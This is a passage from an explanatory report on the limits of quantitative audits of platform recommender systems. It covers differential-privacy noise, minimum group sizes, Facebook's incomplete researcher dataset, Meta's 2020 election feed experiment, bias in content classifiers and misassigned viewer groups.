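With only 1,000 people, the shares at an ε of 0.5 fell to 41 and 8 percent. Most of this fall probably came from the small sample rather than the noise, because the shares were only 52 and 20 percent even at an ε of 1, where the noise changes each count by just one on average. The published table gives the same small-gap figures for samples of 5,000 and 1,000, probably by mistake, so its large-gap figures are safer to use.

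The next table gives the share of estimates within the range for auditors with individual records, again when the true gap was large.

| What was wrong with the data | Parole, with predictions | Parole, without | Insurance, with predictions | Insurance, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the sample | 65% | 68% | 64% | 70% |
| One predictor missing | 12% | under 1% | 51% | under 1% |
| 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | under 1% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
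| Synthetic records | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The shares for smaller samples compare auditors with the same amount of data, but an auditor without predictions has to use some of hers to build her copy, so she has less left. For parole, she would need about 160 percent more data to get at least 90 percent of estimates within the range.

Small samples could also reverse the result. When the true gap for parole was seven percentage points, the gap was reversed in more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people and in 25 percent of samples of 500.

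Synthetic records, which software generates to resemble real ones, consistently made large gaps between groups look smaller. In data from one generator, PrivBayes, groups appeared to be treated equally whether the true gap was small or large. Synthetic records are still useful for testing code, but auditors should not use them to draw conclusions about groups.

Missing predictors caused errors only when the auditor had to run or rebuild the algorithm. If the records already included the algorithm's predictions, she could calculate the gap without the missing predictors. The same should be true of recommenders. An auditor with a complete log of what people saw can calculate exposure rates without knowing every signal the recommender used, but one who runs the recommender on incomplete records may get the wrong rates.

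*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary for general readers, advises taking a worrying disparity seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data more often hide gaps than exaggerate them. This is good advice when predictors are missing or the records are synthetic. It is less safe when values are missing mainly for one group. In the three researchers' own simulations, this pattern exaggerated gaps when the algorithm treated the groups about equally.

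Zaccour and colleagues want organisations to publish group totals as a minimum, and to give auditors individual records to investigate the causes of a gap. But their encouraging results for noisy totals may not apply to video platforms, because each person in their data had one record, while a viewer can have thousands of impressions.

### When noise swamps a group

Zaccour and colleagues used Laplace noise, which consists of random numbers centred on zero. Its typical size depends on the privacy parameter ε and on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one protected unit can change the count:

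standard deviation = √2 × Δ / ε

If a platform uses differential privacy to protect single impressions, adding or removing one changes the count of sensitive impressions by at most 1. With ε at 0.1, the Laplace noise added to that count has a standard deviation of √2 × 1 / 0.1, or about 14.

Noise of 14 is larger than the true count for a group with 10 sensitive impressions out of 200, and the platform would release a negative count for that group nearly one time in five. The same noise makes almost no difference for a group with 10,000 sensitive impressions out of 200,000.

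However, protecting single impressions does not hide a viewer's habits, which show up across many impressions. To protect whole viewers, the platform has to limit how many impressions each can contribute. With a limit of 50, one person can change the count by up to 50, and the standard deviation rises to about 707. The table shows the effect on groups with a true exposure rate of 5 percent, assuming the auditor knows the exact total number of impressions.

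| Sensitive impressions | Noise if the platform protects impressions | Noise if it protects viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 7 percentage points | 354 percentage points |
| 100 of 2,000 | 0.7 points | 35 points |
| 10,000 of 200,000 | 0.007 points | 0.35 points |

Comparing two groups is harder still because both counts have noise. Suppose teenagers have an exposure rate of 5 percent and adults have 4 percent, with 200,000 impressions each. If the platform protects whole viewers, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the result would show the wrong group as more exposed about 3 percent of the time. With 20,000 impressions each, it would do so about 40 percent of the time. An auditor who splits viewers by age, gender and country could easily end up with groups this small.

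Repeating a query is an inefficient way for an auditor to reduce the noise in the answer. If she asks for the same count ten times at an ε of 0.1 and averages the answers, the standard deviation falls from 14 to 4.5, but she uses a total ε of 1 from her privacy budget. A single query at an ε of 1 uses the same amount and has a standard deviation of only 1.4. Auditors who need several attempts to find the right question therefore get noisier answers from the same budget.

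Noise can also limit which statistics auditors get. Many researchers who used a Facebook dataset on the sharing of web links asked for deciles and interquartile ranges, but Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* cites differential privacy as an obstacle to providing them. An auditor looking for heavily exposed viewers would want similar statistics.

Laplace noise raises results as often as it lowers them, whereas a company's refusal to answer awkward questions can hide unfavourable results. An auditor who knows the privacy parameter ε and the query's sensitivity Δ can calculate how far off a result might be, so platforms should disclose both. Large gaps between large groups will usually still be visible despite the noise. However, these calculations do not account for heavily exposed viewers whose impressions exceed the cap.

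### Minimum group sizes

Some data owners withhold results for groups below a minimum size, often called a minimum cell size. Suppose a platform requires at least 100 viewers, and its records for a small country cover 60 viewers aged 13 to 15, 900 aged 16 or 17, and 5,000 adults. An auditor would get no results for the youngest group. If the platform published a total for the whole country, she could subtract the two older groups and recover the youngest group's figure. To prevent this, the platform would also have to withhold the total or a second group.

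It might instead combine the two groups of teenagers. If the younger ones had an exposure rate of 10 percent, the older ones had 2 percent, and all of them watched the same amount, the combined rate would be:

(60 × 10% + 900 × 2%) / 960 = 2.5%

The result is accurate and meets the privacy rule, but it hides that the youngest viewers have five times the rate of the older teenagers. Combining 13- to 15-year-olds from several small countries would protect them equally well and preserve the comparison by age. The auditor may need to request this, since the company's staff might not know which comparison matters most to her.

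Meta's library applies a minimum to posts instead of viewers, showing a view count only for posts with more than 100 views. If 10,000 violent posts had 60 views each and another 100 had 2,000 each, the library would show only 200,000 of their 800,000 total views. A platform that demotes violent posts will probably have many with few views, so an auditor who treated missing counts as zero could seriously underestimate total exposure.

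### The defence of approval

A human reviewer can catch privacy leaks that a simple rule would miss. If a rule requires each query to cover at least 100 viewers, someone could request the number of violent impressions for 101 people in a town, then request it again without one of them. Both queries meet the rule, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals that person's count. A reviewer who read the two requests together would probably notice, but she might not if they arrived months apart or from different researchers. Differential privacy would limit the leak in either case.

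Reviewers may also spot mistakes in an auditor's code, though Beers and Toner give no example. TikTok's review does not seem designed to catch them, since the company checks only for data on individuals. KInIT found that the VCE had no debugging tools or error logs to help researchers find their own mistakes.

The best argument for approval rules is that they have opened previously closed records. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's arrangement avoided extensive legal review and so made the process far easier for both the company and the researchers. Without the right to refuse, Dailymotion might not have taken part, and outsiders might never have learned that two of its algorithms recommended only videos with low suggestiveness scores. Partial findings like this one are useful if readers know they are partial.

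Companies could keep most of these benefits without the power to veto an audit's subject. Reviewers could reject a query because it reveals personal data or contains an error, but not because of what its answer might show, and a regulator could settle disputes. TikTok's stated policy of checking results only for identifiable information is already close to this. But limiting the grounds for rejection is little use without a deadline for returning results. Democracy Reporting International was still waiting for its results after the German election had passed.

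## Can auditors check the data they are given?

Even if a platform promptly approves and answers every query, an auditor who works remotely relies on its staff to load the right records. She can test her own code, but she can't easily tell whether the records cover all viewers or come from the recommender that people normally use. Companies may not guarantee either. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey project, supplied researchers with Facebook data and included a notice in the codebook that Meta did not guarantee the data's "quality, accuracy or completeness" (ANES, 2023).

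### The missing half of Facebook's American users

Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018, gave academics access to a Facebook dataset on web links. The dataset showed how often people saw, clicked and shared each link, by age, gender and country. For Americans, it also included political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the pages they followed.

*Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that in August 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared this dataset with figures Facebook had just published on its most popular posts. The two did not match, and he alerted the company. Facebook then found that it had left out every American user whose political leaning it could not detect, about half of its American users. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (The New York Times, 2021) reports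 that the company told researchers the data for other countries did not appear to be inaccurate.

Facebook apologised on a call with about three dozen researchers on September 10. By then, at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and dozens of papers had relied on it, according to Gary King, the consortium's co-chair, in The Washington Post's *Facebook admits it bungled data it shared with social scientists* (2021). Some researchers told reporters they had lost months of work.

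Two weeks earlier, Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) had published one of the affected papers, *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, which found that older and more conservative Americans were more likely to see links to potential misinformation. They added a notice that their results covered only half of American users. The political comparison may have been less affected than the age comparison, because people with no detectable leaning would not have been in any of the political groups anyway.

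Another team measured how much the error had changed its results. In *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (2021), Allen, Mobius and colleagues warned that the dataset exaggerated the role of fake news because it included only links with at least 100 public shares. Fake news made up 10 percent of clicks in the dataset, about four times its share in a representative sample. When they repeated the analysis on corrected data in a 2022 addendum, the figure fell to 7 percent, about three times the representative share, which still supported their main conclusion. If the users missing from the original data made half of all clicks, only about 4 percent of their clicks were on fake news.

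One researcher feared that Facebook was deliberately undermining the research, but this error had made the company look worse than it should have. Meta's *Updates and differences in the datasets* describes other problems: a programming error in a dataset on how advertisers choose their audiences, and missing data that the company has since marked in a separate column.

Cody Buntain, a member of the consortium, told The Washington Post that researchers would have found the error sooner through routine checks if Facebook had given them richer data. A count of the users included in the totals might have revealed the error, since it would have come to only about half of Facebook's American users.

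An audit of sensitive content could go wrong in the same way. Suppose half of a platform's teenage viewers are so new that it hasn't profiled their interests yet, and its staff accidentally export data only for viewers with profiles. If both groups watch the same amount, and the exposure rate is 3 percent for the profiled teenagers and 9 percent for the new ones, the true rate is 6 percent, but the auditor would report 3 percent.

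### An experiment during emergency changes

Complete records can still mislead an auditor if the recommender was behaving unusually when the platform collected them. This problem arose in a project on the 2020 US election, in which outside academics worked with Meta researchers to study Facebook and Instagram.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the project's experiments. Randomly chosen users got a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020, while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm was protecting people from misinformation.

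Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the project "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for other collaborations. Meta paid for the project, although the academics took no money from the company. The academics controlled the design and the interpretation of the results, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them invent new features to test.

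The academics also did not have the raw data on individual users. They could check the code, and sometimes watched over a shared screen as Meta's staff ran it. In his interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said that Meta had refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher told them they could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding, but former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

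Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), however, states that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that several of them, and Wagner himself, said Meta supplied virtually all the data they requested. This is consistent with Wagner's criticism, because researchers can only request data they know about.

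A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) made a more specific criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. In a separate dataset from Meta, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24 percent lower from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021, a period that covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

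A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed in the experiment had 59. If the emergency changes reduced that number by 24 percent for 51 days, the algorithmic feed would have averaged about 68 without them, or about 78 if the reduction lasted for the whole experiment. The ordinary algorithmic feed would then still have had 22 to 32 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41 percent less.

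This calculation assumes that the changes affected only the algorithmic feed. It also mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy", since Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news sites while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with at least two reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the period they studied does not exactly match the experiment's.

The editors of *Science*, which had published the experiment, thought the criticism important enough for an editorial, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that readers should not apply the results to other periods. They stood by their overall conclusions and noted that they had acknowledged in the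 paper that a different algorithm could have produced different results. This reply is fair, but readers of the paper could not have known how unusual the algorithm was during the experiment.

Meta said it had been open about the changes. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers did not discuss them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

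The researchers registered their plan before the experiment, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knew researchers were studying it could therefore change its algorithm to improve its image. They don't present evidence that Meta did so.

### A guaranteed ceiling on exposure

A platform might also improve its audit score without reducing anyone's exposure to harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes a safeguard against this for audits that measure what a protected group, such as minors, receives.

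Their model treats each version of an item separately, because the same video can appear with different captions or thumbnails. For each version v, x(v) is the share of the group's recommendations that go to it, h(v) is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and m(v) is the score between 0 and 1 that an automatic detector gives it. Then:

harmful exposure: H = Σ x(v) × h(v)

measured score: M = Σ x(v) × m(v)

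H is the share of the group's recommendations that are harmful. The auditor cannot observe H, so she uses M, which is calculated from the detector's scores, and sets a limit that the platform must meet. But suppose the detector scores one version of a violent video 0.9 and an equally violent version 0.1. If the platform recommended only the second version to the group, M would be 0.1 even though H was 1.

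Burnat and Davidson's solution is to give every version of an item the highest score that any version of it receives. In the example, both versions would count as 0.9, so M would be 0.9 whichever one the platform showed. They prove that harmful exposure then has a ceiling:

H ≤ M / α + η

The auditor finds α by taking each harmful item's highest score and choosing the lowest of these. The term η is the largest share of recommendations that could go to versions with wrong labels. If M is 0.20, α is 0.90 and there are no labelling errors, at most 22.2 percent of the group's recommendations are harmful. If η is 0.18 instead, the limit rises to 40.2 percent.

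The guarantee holds whatever mix of recommendations the platform chooses, provided the auditor decides in advance which versions are equivalent and the platform doesn't introduce new kinds of version. People may disagree about which versions of violent content are equivalent, for example whether a blurred image is as harmful as a clear one. The detector also has to recognise at least one version of every harmful item. If it scored every version of one item at 0.05 or less, the ceiling would be at least 400 percent, which is useless.

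The hardest assumption to meet is the limit on labelling errors, which must hold for each version separately. A low average error rate is not enough, because the platform could mostly recommend the few versions with wrong labels. Burnat and Davidson estimate that checking an item with 20 versions would take three people about 20 minutes each, so an auditor could check a small set of items but not a whole video platform.

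An illustration of the method uses HateCheck, a public collection of 3,728 test cases for hate-speech detectors. Four sentences that express hatred of women, each with a different verb, are treated as versions of one item. A larger example has three harmful items and one harmless one. If M cannot exceed 0.20, the recommendations that benefit the platform most produce harmful exposure of 47.2 percent when each version keeps its own score, and 17.2 percent under the highest-score rule. Although the sentences come from HateCheck, the scores are invented, so the example does not test any real detector or platform.

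A ceiling on each group's exposure rate is not enough to show whether exposure is unequal. If teenagers and adults both have a ceiling of 22 percent, their actual rates could be equal, or 20 and 2 percent. Burnat and Davidson also assume that the auditor can obtain the data she needs, and their method does not check whether those data are complete. If half of a group's impressions were missing from the records, a ceiling of 22.2 percent would apply only to the other half, and the group's true rate could be as high as 61.1 percent.

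### Comparing the records with outside samples

Researchers found both problems at Facebook by comparing one data source with another. Allen and colleagues' first analysis already contained a sign that users were missing. They limited an outside sample from Nielsen, a company that measures audiences, to the links in Facebook's dataset. Fake news made up 7 percent of clicks in that sample, compared with 10 percent in Facebook's data. At the time, the difference could have had other causes, such as people using phones in one sample and computers in the other. It disappeared when Facebook corrected its data.

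A comparison can also confirm a platform's figures while raising doubts about its choice of measure. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) used a panel of Facebook users to check the company's lists of popular content. The Markup got similar rankings when it counted how many people saw each website's links, as Facebook did. But when it counted impressions, many sensationalist sites appeared more often than mainstream news.

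Auditors could check the data more directly through data donation, if the platform agreed to look up volunteers' impressions in its records. If the records left out half of all users, ten randomly chosen volunteers would include at least one missing user 99.9 percent of the time. If the records instead left out a random 5 percent of impressions, checking 100 impressions would find at least one missing 99.4 percent of the time.

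Real volunteers are not a random sample, though, and a small panel could easily miss an error that affected only a few heavily exposed viewers. The panel also needs to run long enough. Volunteers who took part only in the weeks after the 2020 election would have seen the same emergency feed that Facebook recorded, so their data would have matched Facebook's.

### Snapshots, enclaves and inspections

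Data can also change between queries. Bailey and colleagues could use the Facebook dataset only on the company's servers. The version they analysed in May 2021 covered a longer period than the one described in 2020, and they could not verify what else had changed.

A signed snapshot would let an auditor detect whether later queries ran on different data. The platform makes a fixed copy of the records, calculates a short digital fingerprint from it, and publishes the fingerprint with a signature. Changing even one record would change the fingerprint. But a snapshot preserves any mistakes already in the data, so a signed copy of the Social Science One data would still have lacked half of American users. A snapshot can also conflict with users' right to delete their data, so the platform may need to record deletions instead of keeping the original copy forever.

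A secure enclave addresses a different risk, that the platform runs code other than what the auditor submitted. Beers and Toner report that in the British government's trial with Anthropic, the enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. These certificates are better evidence than watching someone else's shared screen, but they do not prove that the records are complete or that a recommender inside the enclave is the one viewers use. Beers and Toner mention checks for deleted logs and substituted models only as possible future additions.

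A regulator with the power to inspect a platform's systems could look for these remaining problems. Inspectors could choose viewers and times at random, then trace each impression from the live system to the records that auditors receive. They could read the code that exports the data, where they might have noticed that Facebook was excluding users without a political leaning. A history of changes to the recommender would also have shown them the emergency measures in 2020.

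Inspectors can't recover an impression that the platform never logged, and the recommender may change after they leave. They also depend on employees to explain unfamiliar systems. If those employees answer only exactly what they are asked, as former Meta staff told Wagner they would, inspectors may need engineers of their own who know what to ask.

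## Errors in content labels and viewer groups

An auditor with complete and accurate records still has to decide which videos were violent or sexual, and which viewers were teenagers, boys or girls. Mistakes in either can create a false exposure gap or hide a real one.

### How wrong labels change a gap

Labels can go wrong in two ways. Sensitivity (or recall) is the share of sensitive impressions that a label correctly flags. Specificity is the share of other impressions that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged impressions are therefore a mixture of sensitive ones that the label caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

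observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose groups A and B each get 1,000 impressions, 50 of them sensitive. A classifier catches 80 percent of the sensitive ones, or 40 in each group. But its specificity is 98 percent for the videos A watches and 94 percent for those B watches, so it wrongly flags 19 of A's 950 harmless impressions and 57 of B's.

A: 0.80 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 5.9%

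B: 0.80 × 5% + 0.06 × 95% = 9.7%

The auditor would report that B's exposure rate is 1.6 times A's, although both true rates are 5 percent. Collecting more impressions would only make her more confident in the wrong ratio. A small difference in specificity has a large effect because harmless impressions outnumber sensitive ones 19 to 1.

The same classifier could also hide a real gap. If the true rates were 8 percent for A and 3 percent for B, it would flag 8.2 percent of impressions in both groups.

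When the error rates are the same for both groups, they can't create a gap, but they do shrink one:

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, true rates of 6 and 2 percent would appear as 6.7 and 3.6 percent. The difference falls from 4 percentage points to 3.1, and the ratio from 3 to 1.9.

### The correction and what it costs

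An auditor who knows the error rates can work backwards, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A: (0.059 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 5%

B: (0.097 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.94 − 1) = 5%

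*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a guide for epidemiologists, explains how to apply the correction within each group, using that group's own error rates. Separate rates are essential because using the average specificity of 96 percent for both groups would give estimates of 2.5 percent for A and 7.5 percent for B, increasing the false ratio from 1.6 to 3.

To measure the error rates, people have to label a sample of what each group saw. Most of this labeling is needed to estimate specificity, because an error of one percentage point in the estimate of B's specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.3 points, while the same error in sensitivity moves it by less than 0.1. With only 48 harmless impressions from B, the standard error of the corrected rate would be at least 4.4 points, almost as large as the rate itself. To reduce the part of the standard error that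 comes from specificity to half a point, the auditor would need about 3,700 harmless impressions from B and 1,200 from A.

A random sample of B's impressions would have to contain about 3,900 to include that many harmless ones. But once people had labelled all 3,900, the auditor could calculate B's exposure rate directly from the labels, with a standard error of only 0.35 points. The correction is therefore most useful when she can reuse the error rates, for example in later months. She then has to assume that they have not changed, though the recommender may be showing different videos, which the classifier labels less accurately. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), on automatic scoring of AI systems, points out that a larger labelled sample would narrow the margin of error but not remove this assumption.

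The TikTok estimates for France and Italy differ greatly depending on the correction method. Saffari and Pierri corrected their rates with precision and recall, which would put the 13-year-olds' winter rate at about 37 percent in both countries. Their hand-labelled videos imply a sensitivity of roughly 33 percent in France and 60 percent in Italy, and a specificity of roughly 92 percent in France and 85 percent in Italy. With these values, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a rate of about 65 percent for France and 30 percent for Italy.

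The two methods disagree because the first assumes that precision is the same in the feed as in the labelled sample, while the second assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same. France's sample had only about 20 harmful videos, so the sensitivity estimate for France is very uncertain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the second correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, and for France it is about 0.25. Neither corrected figure is reliable enough to compare the countries.

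### Classifiers that rate women as more suggestive

A classifier's specificity can differ between groups of viewers if it mislabels content showing some kinds of people more often and the groups watch different people. In The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists tested classifiers sold by Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photos of men and women in underwear, exercising or having medical tests. The classifiers rated photos of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable photos of men.

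Google's classifier gave the highest score for "raciness" to a US National Cancer Institute photo demonstrating a breast examination. Amazon's labelled the same photo as explicit nudity, and Microsoft's rated it explicitly sexual with 82 percent confidence. Microsoft's also rated a photo of a pregnant belly sexually suggestive with 90 percent confidence.

In the most informative test, one of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, posed for Microsoft's classifier. Bare-chested in long trousers, he scored below 22 percent. He scored 97 percent when he put on a bra, which covered more of his skin, and 99 percent when the bra was next to him. The classifier was evidently reacting to the bra rather than to how much of his body was visible.

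The journalists also posted two photos on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. A photo of two women in underwear, which Microsoft's classifier had scored at 96 percent, got eight views in an hour. A photo of two men in underwear, which had scored 14 percent, got 655. This is weak evidence that the classifier limited the first post's reach, because two posts can get different numbers of views for many reasons. LinkedIn also did not say whether it used that classifier, only that it combined automated techniques, human reviews and reports from members.

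Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said initial results did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women. Google said it was still improving its classifiers. Amazon said its tool only supplied labels for human moderators to evaluate, and Meta declined to comment. Microsoft's reply could be true even if all the journalists' examples were accurate, because the journalists did not test a random sample. But The Guardian quotes no figures from Microsoft. The company had meanwhile replaced a demonstration page where anyone could test a photo with one that required an account and some code.

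Two later studies measured error rates for other classifiers. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three "not safe for work" (NSFW) classifiers that developers use to filter images for AI systems. The researchers used over 22,000 photos of people from two public collections and treated every photo as safe. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three more classifiers on 3,173 artistic nudes. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier wrongly flagged. For the first study, it covers only the more difficult of the two collections.

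| Classifier | Images | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | Web photos | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | Web photos | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| CLIP-distance | Web photos | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| NudeNet | Artistic nudes | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| OpenNSFW2 | Artistic nudes | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| Private Detector | Artistic nudes | 7.7% | 4.5% |

Some of the web photos may not have been entirely safe, which would exaggerate the error rates. But the CLIP-classifier also flagged women more often in the other collection, where it flagged 5.1 percent of photos of women and 0.8 percent of photos of men. Many of the women it flagged were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Leu and colleagues found that the classifier often based its decisions on women's faces. It also flagged 12.3 percent of photos of people who looked 15 to 29 years old, compared with 3.5 percent for those who looked 30 to 64.

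A classifier with a low false positive rate can still miss a lot of explicit content. Private Detector flagged the fewest artistic nudes, but when Riccio and colleagues tested it on 3,043 pornographic images, it caught only 72 percent, while the other two classifiers caught about 95 percent. Leu and colleagues did not measure how much their classifiers missed, because they lacked a reliable collection of NSFW images and had ethical concerns about downloading one. An auditor would need both false positive and false negative rates to correct for gender bias.

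She also can't assume that the bias always goes in the same direction. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) ran newer AI models that give reasons for their decisions on the same collection of web photos. Two of the models were stricter on images of men, and two on images of women.

Because these errors depend on who appears in an image, they can create a false gap in exposure between groups of viewers. For example, two groups might see no sensitive images, but women appear in 60 percent of the first group's images and 30 percent of the second's, and men appear in the rest. With the CLIP-classifier's error rates for web photos, the auditor would report an exposure rate of 11.4 percent for the first group and 6.0 percent for the second.

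### Taking the platform's score as the truth

Some investigations audit a company's products using the company's own software to score content. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) analysed over 20,000 images and websites and found that searches for "Brazilian women" or "Thai women" were more likely to produce racy results than searches for "American women". It measured raciness with Google's image analysis software. If that software overrates the raciness of beach photos, some of the difference could come from how many beach photos each search returned.

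If an auditor defines a sensitive video as one with a suggestiveness score of at least 0.5, the cut-off in the Dailymotion audit, the score is correct by definition. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 100 percent, and the auditor cannot find a mistake with queries that use only the score.

This matters most if the platform filters recommendations by the same score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate videos are sensitive, and the score has a true sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. The filter removes 40 sensitive videos and 19 harmless ones, which leaves 10 sensitive videos among 941. If the recommender shows the remaining videos equally often, the exposure rate is 1.1 percent, but an audit based on the score would report zero.

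To test the score, people have to label videos from both sides of the cut-off without seeing the videos' scores. An auditor with remote access could ask for the IDs of a random sample of public videos in each score band, for each viewer group, and watch the videos on the platform. She would need a large sample from below the cut-off, where missed videos are rare but matter most.

A single score for violence and sexual content makes this harder, because classifiers don't detect both equally well. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation system caught 69 percent of violent images in tests on AI-generated images. Suppose a combined score catches 69 percent of violent impressions and 90 percent of sexual ones. In the earlier example, boys' rates were 3 percent for violence and 1 percent for sexual content, and girls' were the reverse. The score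 would flag 3.0 percent of impressions for boys and 3.4 percent for girls, even with no false alarms and although each group's rates total 4 percent. To correct this, the auditor would need to know how much of each group's exposure was violent, which a combined score doesn't show.

Still images may also miss violence. Saffari and Pierri used the same model to label videos both whole and as eight frames with text. It labelled 126 as mainly graphic from the whole video and 98 from the frames. The researchers could not establish which set of labels was more accurate.

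Separate scores for violence and sexual content would not eliminate all labeling errors. In *What counts as harm?*, Tranchese (2026) tested commercial classifiers on 100 thumbnails from pornography. The classifiers flagged guns as violent but missed acts such as strangulation. Tranchese argues that these tools treat violence and pornography as mutually exclusive. Not everyone accepts the feminist definition of violence she applies, but an auditor who does could not rely on such a tool's violence score for sexual videos.

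### Viewers in the wrong group

Platforms often know a viewer's age only because the viewer typed in a date of birth. If teenagers who claim to be adults saw the same things as other teenagers, their false ages would merely shrink the gap. But some may lie precisely to get past an age restriction. Consider a platform with these impressions:

| Viewers | Impressions | Exposure rate |
|---|---|---|
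| Teenagers with their real age | 600 | 6% |
| Teenagers registered as adults | 400 | 15% |
| Adults | 3,600 | 2% |

By registered age, the rate is 6 percent for teenagers and 3.3 percent for adults, a gap of 2.7 points. The true rates are 9.6 percent for all teenagers and 2 percent for adults, a gap of 7.6 points. A stricter age restriction could lower the rate for registered teenagers while leading more teenagers to register as adults (the second row).

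Auditors can sometimes avoid guessing by linking accounts to outside records. Ghosh and colleagues relied on Twitter accounts matched to voter records. Compared with a Pew Research Center sample of Twitter users, these accounts included slightly too few Hispanic users and far too few Asian users. Voter records are also of little use for studying teenagers, since most can't register to vote.

Without such records, auditors may have to infer someone's group from a proxy. American lenders generally cannot ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and neighbourhoods. These estimates helped support a $98 million fine against a car lender, but later research suggested that they exaggerated racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why this method can exaggerate them.

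One of their examples has two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. In the rich one, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B, and in the poor one the numbers are reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B, a gap of 40 points. But an auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group gets rates of 100 and 0 percent, a gap of 100 points. Her mistakes are correlated with approval, because the members of B she counts as A are exactly the ones who got loans.

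Chen and colleagues propose a weighted method that counts each applicant in the rich neighbourhood as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and the reverse in the poor one. In this example the method gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because neighbours have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. In a second example, members of B do better than their neighbours from A. The true gap is 10 points, but assigning everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group gives 46, and the weighted method gives 18. If members of A did better than their neighbours from B, the weighted method would underestimate the gap.

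They then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their own race. Assigning each person to a single group overestimated the gaps, and weighting underestimated them. An auditor can't assume that the true gap will always lie between the two estimates, because both were too high in the second example.

A proxy based on viewing habits would be even worse for an exposure audit. Suppose 100 boys and 100 girls all watch the same amount. In each group, 20 watch many fights and have an exposure rate of 10 percent, while the others have a rate of 1 percent, so both groups have an overall rate of 2.8 percent. If the platform's software labels everyone who watches many fights as a boy, and labels everyone else correctly, the inferred boys have a rate of 4 percent and the inferred girls 1 percent. The auditor would find a fourfold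 gap caused entirely by the mislabeling.

### When an auditor can give only a range

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that when an auditor has outcomes in one dataset and group membership in another, such as a census, the data generally fit many different gaps between groups. More records of the same kind would not narrow these down to one, and better software may not either.

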